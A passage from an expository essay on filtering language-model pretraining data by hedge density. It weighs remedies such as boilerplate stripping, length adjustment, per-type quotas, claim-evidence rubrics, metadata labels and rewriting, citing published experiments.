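Counting hedges by program takes so little computation that it can be done for every answer from all four models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a list of emphatic words, such as "definitely", "certainly" and "obviously", as well as their hedge list. With both lists, a program can distinguish hedged, plain and emphatic answers.

Automatic counters also let one model audit another. In one experiment from *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a Gemini model looked for kinds of questions that a GPT model answered without hedging words. The researchers then used 100 new questions to test each pattern the Gemini model reported.

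Many of the patterns failed this test. An auditor that only asked the GPT model about its own habits reported 7.5 patterns on average, of which 0.85 held up. An auditor that planned its questions and logged the results also reported 7.5, of which 6.2 held up. The paper's own method, which repeats a statistical test as results come in and drops weak patterns, reported about 12, and nearly all of them held up.

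The same mistake is easy to make with the four-model test. After reading a few hundred answers, a developer could notice that model B hedges more about medicine and less about history, even though the difference is due to chance. A developer who writes down the expected differences in advance and tests any unexpected ones on new questions will mistake fewer chance differences for real ones.

A replicated pattern can still depend on which words are counted as hedges. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list includes "likely" and leaves out "I think". Raters can also disagree when they use the same definitions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, their agreement on how cautious answers were was initially only 0.498, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. It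 reached 1 after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

The developer could therefore score the same answers with two lists of hedges. If B hedges more than A on one list and less on the other, the filter has changed which hedges the model uses, and the total is a poor measure of its caution. Someone also has to read a few hundred answers to see what the hedges apply to. In "The capital is Paris, which may surprise some visitors", a program would count "may" as a hedge, although it doesn't apply to the answer itself.

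## Correcting the filter

A developer can repair a faulty hedge filter with little effort by cleaning the text before scoring or changing how the cut-off works. Judging individual claims, labelling the whole corpus or rewriting documents takes much more effort. Each remedy leaves some faults in place, so the choice depends on the results of the audit and the model tests.

### Stripping boilerplate before scoring

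A standard footer can push a short article over the cut-off, as in the earlier invented example. Removing such text before counting fixes this.

Deduplication requires the fewest resources of any method. A program splits each page into lines, counts how many other pages contain each line, and deletes the lines that recur too often. This needs no labelled examples and works well on a disclaimer that a publisher prints word for word under every article, but it misses disclaimers that vary from page to page. Removing only whole duplicate documents, as some developers do, leaves the footers in place.

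Labelling lines by content can catch the variants. For *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents, which had already been through standard cleaning. After the researchers corrected and merged the labels, 86% of the lines counted as clean, 2.2% as promotion or spam and 0.9% as legal or administrative text. They then trained a smaller classifier to apply the labels to 10 billion tokens.

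The researchers tested the cleaning by training 124-million-parameter models on the original and the cleaned text, five times each. The models trained on cleaned text reached the other models' best score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, in about a third less training time. This suggests that the cleaning did no harm, at least in small models on one benchmark. They did not measure hedging or compare their method with deleting the same amount of text at random.

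The classifier classifies each line separately, so it can't distinguish "this treatment may not be suitable for you" in a footer from the same sentence in a doctor's advice about a particular drug. Most of its mistakes leave bad lines in, which is safer here than removing good ones.

The developer can strip a copy of each page for scoring and still train the model on the full page, which avoids losing useful text. Two of the labels need care, though. The scheme treats citations (2.7% of lines) as low-quality text, although they can show why a writer hedged or didn't. A privacy policy may consist almost entirely of legal lines, which leaves almost nothing to score. The developer would need a separate rule for these pages, such as keeping a random sample.

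Stripping boilerplate has no effect on hedges in the main text, whatever their purpose.

### Adjusting scores for length

Short documents pass a strict cut-off more easily because chance affects their scores more. One correction is to add the same stretch of average text to every document before calculating its density:

adjusted density = 1,000 × (hedges + added hedges) / (words + added words)

Suppose the average is 10 hedges per 1,000 words, and the developer adds 1,000 words and 10 hedges to each document's counts. A 100-word post with two hedges then scores 12/1,100, or 10.9 per 1,000 words, instead of 20. A 5,000-word paper with 125 hedges falls only from 25 to 22.5. Under a standard statistical model, adding 1,000 words is about right if writers' long-run densities have a standard deviation of about 3 hedges per 1,000 words. If writers differ more than that, the developer should add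 less.

The correction can easily be too strong. With these numbers, a 100-word post needs 12 hedges to reach a cut-off of 20, so the filter would drop nearly all short posts. To avoid this, the developer could group documents by length and keep the same share of each group. This would keep short posts in the corpus, but chance would still largely determine which ones passed. Scoring whole threads instead of single posts would help more, where the corpus allows it.

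Both adjustments follow from probability theory, but no published experiment appears to have tested them on a hedge score. They don't help with a long privacy policy, which scores high because it hedges often rather than by chance.

### Setting the cut inside each document type

If the filter has changed the mix of document types, the developer can give each type the same share of the token budget as it has in the unfiltered corpus and rank documents only against others of the same type. Legal notices that make up 0.6% of the corpus would then make up 0.6% of the filtered text. Every amplification factor would be 1, so the between-type effect would disappear.

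Wettig and colleagues tested this kind of selection with quality filters, though they changed the shares instead of preserving them. They first looked for a mix that would improve scores on two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. They trained 512 very small models on different mixes of topics, and another 512 on different mixes of formats. In each case, they fitted a statistical model to predict benchmark performance from the mix, then searched for the mix with the best predicted performance.

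The researchers set a target for each of the 576 combinations of topic and format, such as academic writing about health, by multiplying the topic's chosen share by the format's chosen share. They then applied a quality filter separately within each combination until they had met its target, so the cut-off varied from one combination to another. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks for models with 1 billion parameters.

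| Choice of documents | Without the optimised mix | With the optimised mix |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| DCLM-fasttext | 55.1 | 56.1 |

With the mix held fixed, both filters still beat random selection by about 1.5 points, so choosing documents within types can be worthwhile. But FineWeb-Edu's rise from 54.2 to 56.2 depends on a mix designed for two of the nine benchmarks. Its HellaSwag score rose from 56.0 to 62.5, while its MMLU score hardly changed. No model in the comparison combined the original mix with filtering inside each type, so the comparison doesn't show whether preserving the original shares would help or hurt.

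Some developers already combine quotas with rankings. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing clear noise, sorting the remaining documents by a continuous score and filling data quotas from the top of the ranking. Hedge density could replace that score without much extra engineering.

Even with fixed genre shares, the filter still favors hedged text within each genre. Suppose two companies both record their customers' locations and sell them. The first writes, "We record your location every ten minutes and sell it to two advertisers." The second writes, "We may record your location and may share it with selected partners." The second notice contains two hedges and the first contains none, so a filter applied within legal notices keeps the second. The corpus would then contain the right number of legal notices but only the most evasive ones.

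A developer could partly correct the filter by using the hedge score only in text types where hedges often express the writer's doubt, such as research papers, and sampling legal notices and product pages at random. This would preserve each type's share of the corpus without favouring evasive companies. The filter could still keep a larger share of marketing papers than of physics papers, unless the developer also set quotas by topic.

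### Scoring claims against their evidence

To reward careful writing, the score has to consider why a writer hedged. A language model could rate documents with a rubric like this one:

A corrected filter should record how strongly the writer states each factual claim and what support the document gives for it. It should ignore requests, instructions and permissions granted to the reader.

- **2:** The strength of the claim fits the stated evidence, or the claim is an established fact and the writer states it plainly.
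- **1:** The document gives too little information to judge.
- **0:** The claim is stronger or weaker than the evidence supports, or the writer hedges about something they must know.

The document's score is the average of its claims' scores. The table applies the rubric to three invented sentences and compares the results with a hedge count.

| Sentence | Hedges per 1,000 words | Rubric score | Reason |
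|---|---|---|---|
| "Eleven of 40 patients improved, but the trial had no control group, so the drug may not be the cause." | 50 | 2 | The missing control group justifies the doubt |
| "We may share your data with selected partners." | 125 | 0 | The company knows whether it shares the data |
| "Cells make proteins in two stages, transcription and translation." | 0 | 2 | Textbooks agree on this |

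The hedge count ranks the company's sentence first and the textbook's last, but the rubric gives full marks to the two justified sentences and none to the company's.

The rubric can't detect invented evidence. An advertisement that confidently reports the result of an invented trial of 10,000 patients would score 2. Research papers also state their evidence more often than forum posts do, so filtering by the rubric could increase the share of academic text, and the filter would still need quotas for each document type.

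Judging the strength of a claim is hard even for people. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 240 pairs of texts to 129 people and asked which text in each pair expressed more certainty. Agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgement better than a typical participant did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34. Small classifiers that scored one text at a time did worse, giving nearly all texts high scores and failing to reliably detect changes the researchers had made on purpose.

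GPT-5.4 mini had an easier task than a filter would, because it compared two versions of the same claim, while a filter has only one version of each document. The developer could at least test the rubric on altered copies, for example by changing "may not be the cause" to "is not the cause" and checking that the score falls.

Errors in the ratings carry over into the selection. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that randomly flipping labels made a filter substantially worse. Token-level classifiers generalised well from poor labels, but document-level classifiers did not. That study filtered out unwanted knowledge, so its results may not apply to hedging, but they are a reason to train the small model on ratings of individual claims instead of one rating per document.

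### Keeping the text and labelling it

All the remedies so far discard documents. The developer could instead keep the whole corpus and mark the text, so that the model learns from evasive writing without adopting it as a default.

An early version of this idea is conditional training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. To generate text, they prompted the trained model with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. Filtering out toxic documents worked less well. The models had only 124 million parameters, and the study did not test hedging.

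For hedging, the marker would have to record whether a sentence's wording fits its evidence. If it recorded only whether the sentence contained a hedge, the "good" marker would be a request for more hedges. The developer therefore still needs to apply the claim rubric to every sentence. SYNTH, the synthetic corpus with deliberate uncertainty markers, avoided this problem because its developers generated the markers along with the text.

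Labelling documents by source takes much less work, because most web corpora already include each page's address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Replacing each name with a random string worked equally well, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together.

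The labels also affected the model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Source labels might likewise help a model learn that "we may share your data" belongs on corporate sites, but Gao and colleagues did not measure hedging or study what happens after post-training.

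Broad labels may not be enough. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of label on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With page addresses or fine-grained quality scores, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores rounded to whole numbers and WebOrganizer's topic and format labels had no noticeable effect. But these results concern benchmark scores. Steering a model's output is closer to what a developer would want here, and the paper cites earlier work in which topic and format labels did this better than site names.

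Labels can also make a model perform worse without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on sequences generated by artificial grammars, with labels for the grammar rules on half of them. The models then completed new sequences without labels. Given the first five tokens, the model trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, and the one trained with the most detailed labels never did. Given 25 tokens, both succeeded slightly over 80% of the time. The model trained with labels had apparently not learned to recognise the grammar from a few tokens.

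A short question from a user also gives a model little information about which register to use. If the same weakness appeared in real text, a model trained with labels might default to the wrong register, including its level of hedging. Training without labels at the end, as Gao and colleagues did, may prevent this. Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled text throughout training, so their result doesn't show whether a final unlabelled stage would help.

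### Rewriting documents

A developer could also instruct a language model to rewrite the training text, removing empty hedges and matching each claim to its evidence. In principle this repairs the documents, but the model has only the text to work from. If a document says a company "may" share its customers' data, the model can't check whether the company does, so it can only keep "may" or guess.

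Models also change the certainty of text when nobody asks them to. Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase 397 scientific findings or rewrite them as news, and to paraphrase or simplify 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then classified each new version as expressing more, less, or about the same certainty as the original.

When the models paraphrased scientific findings, 37.5% to 64% of the outputs differed in certainty from the original. The range was 44% to 75% for news rewrites and 12.5% to 38% for the radiology tasks. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception in the radiology sentences, where it lowered certainty more often. In one case, a model turned a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray into a definite one.

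Repeated paraphrasing can further increase the certainty that a text expresses. After Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences once, 20% expressed more certainty than the originals. After five rounds, with the model paraphrasing its own previous version each time, 40% did. In the scientific findings, nearly all the change happened in the first round. A corpus that already contains machine-written paraphrases might therefore lose more of its expressed uncertainty each time a developer rewrites it, at least in some fields.

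Instructions help only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases in certainty became about as common as decreases, which removed the overall bias towards confidence but still left many individual claims with the wrong strength. Larger models didn't solve the problem either. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of its news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

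A developer who rewrites text should therefore compare every new version with its source and reject those that change a claim's strength without a reason. The judge that Belem and colleagues used suits this purpose because it compares two versions of one sentence, but they tested it less thoroughly on whole documents. If 40% of the paraphrases failed, the developer would have to discard or redo them.

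### The case for leaving hedging out of the filter

Given these difficulties, a developer might reasonably decide not to filter on hedging. The base models that Zhou and colleagues tested used plenty of hedges, and experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that post-training can teach a model to express doubt where it is warranted.

Filtering also discards text that a large model could learn from. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models did best on filtered text. But among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained long enough on the unfiltered sample predicted new text better than those trained on any filtered version. Even adding documents whose words had been shuffled eventually helped the larger models.

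This evidence has limits. The researchers trained models with many passes over small samples, and they predict that unfiltered text would give better results than filtered text for a corpus of 240 trillion tokens only at around 10³⁰ computing operations. They also measured how well the models predicted text, which doesn't show whether a model hedges in the right places. Their results still suggest that a filter should have a clear benefit if it discards 85% of a corpus.

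Adding text may work better than removing it. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the corpus and found that also removing existing discussion of AI brought only marginal further gains, which shrank after post-training. A developer could similarly add a modest number of documents that hedge well, though whether this would work for hedging is unknown.

The main reply to this case is that a developer who ignores hedging still selects a register, because few developers train on unfiltered text and the usual quality filters favour some kinds of text over others. FineWeb-Edu did not measure hedging, but it quadrupled the share of encyclopedia-style articles and so probably also favoured the way encyclopedias express doubt.

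The reply is right, but it supports measuring hedges before and after every filter more than it supports selecting text for them. An existing filter may have removed most of the cautious forum posts or doubled the number of cautious papers, and a developer should know which happened. Adding a hedge filter needs its own justification.

### Choosing a remedy

The table lists each remedy with the finding that would justify it. Several remedies can apply at once, and quotas for document types are useful alongside any filtering score.

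| What the developer finds | Remedy | What remains wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages pass because of footers | Strip boilerplate from the scored copy | Empty hedges in the main text | Cleaning helped small models on one benchmark (Henriksson and colleagues) |
| Short documents pass by chance | Adjust for length or score whole threads | Long documents with empty hedges | Calculation only |
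| The mix of document types has shifted | Set a quota and cut-off for each type | The most evasive documents within a type still pass | Quotas improved two quality filters, with a mix chosen for two benchmarks (Wettig and colleagues) |
| Empty hedges pass and plain facts fail | Rate claims against their evidence | Invented evidence, rating errors, high cost | No test of such a rubric; people often disagree about certainty (Belem and colleagues) |
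| The filter discards too much useful text | Keep everything and label it | The model may depend on labels; post-training may undo the effect | Labels reduced toxicity (Korbak and colleagues) and sped up training (Gao and colleagues); hedging untested |
| The corpus has too little well-hedged text | Rewrite documents and check each against its source | Many claims change in strength | Instructions left about 40% of paraphrases altered (Belem and colleagues) |
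| The filtered model hedges more, but no more accurately | Drop the hedge filter and teach hedging in post-training | Other filters still select a register | Fine-tuning taught a model to say "I don't know" when it should (Kang and colleagues) |
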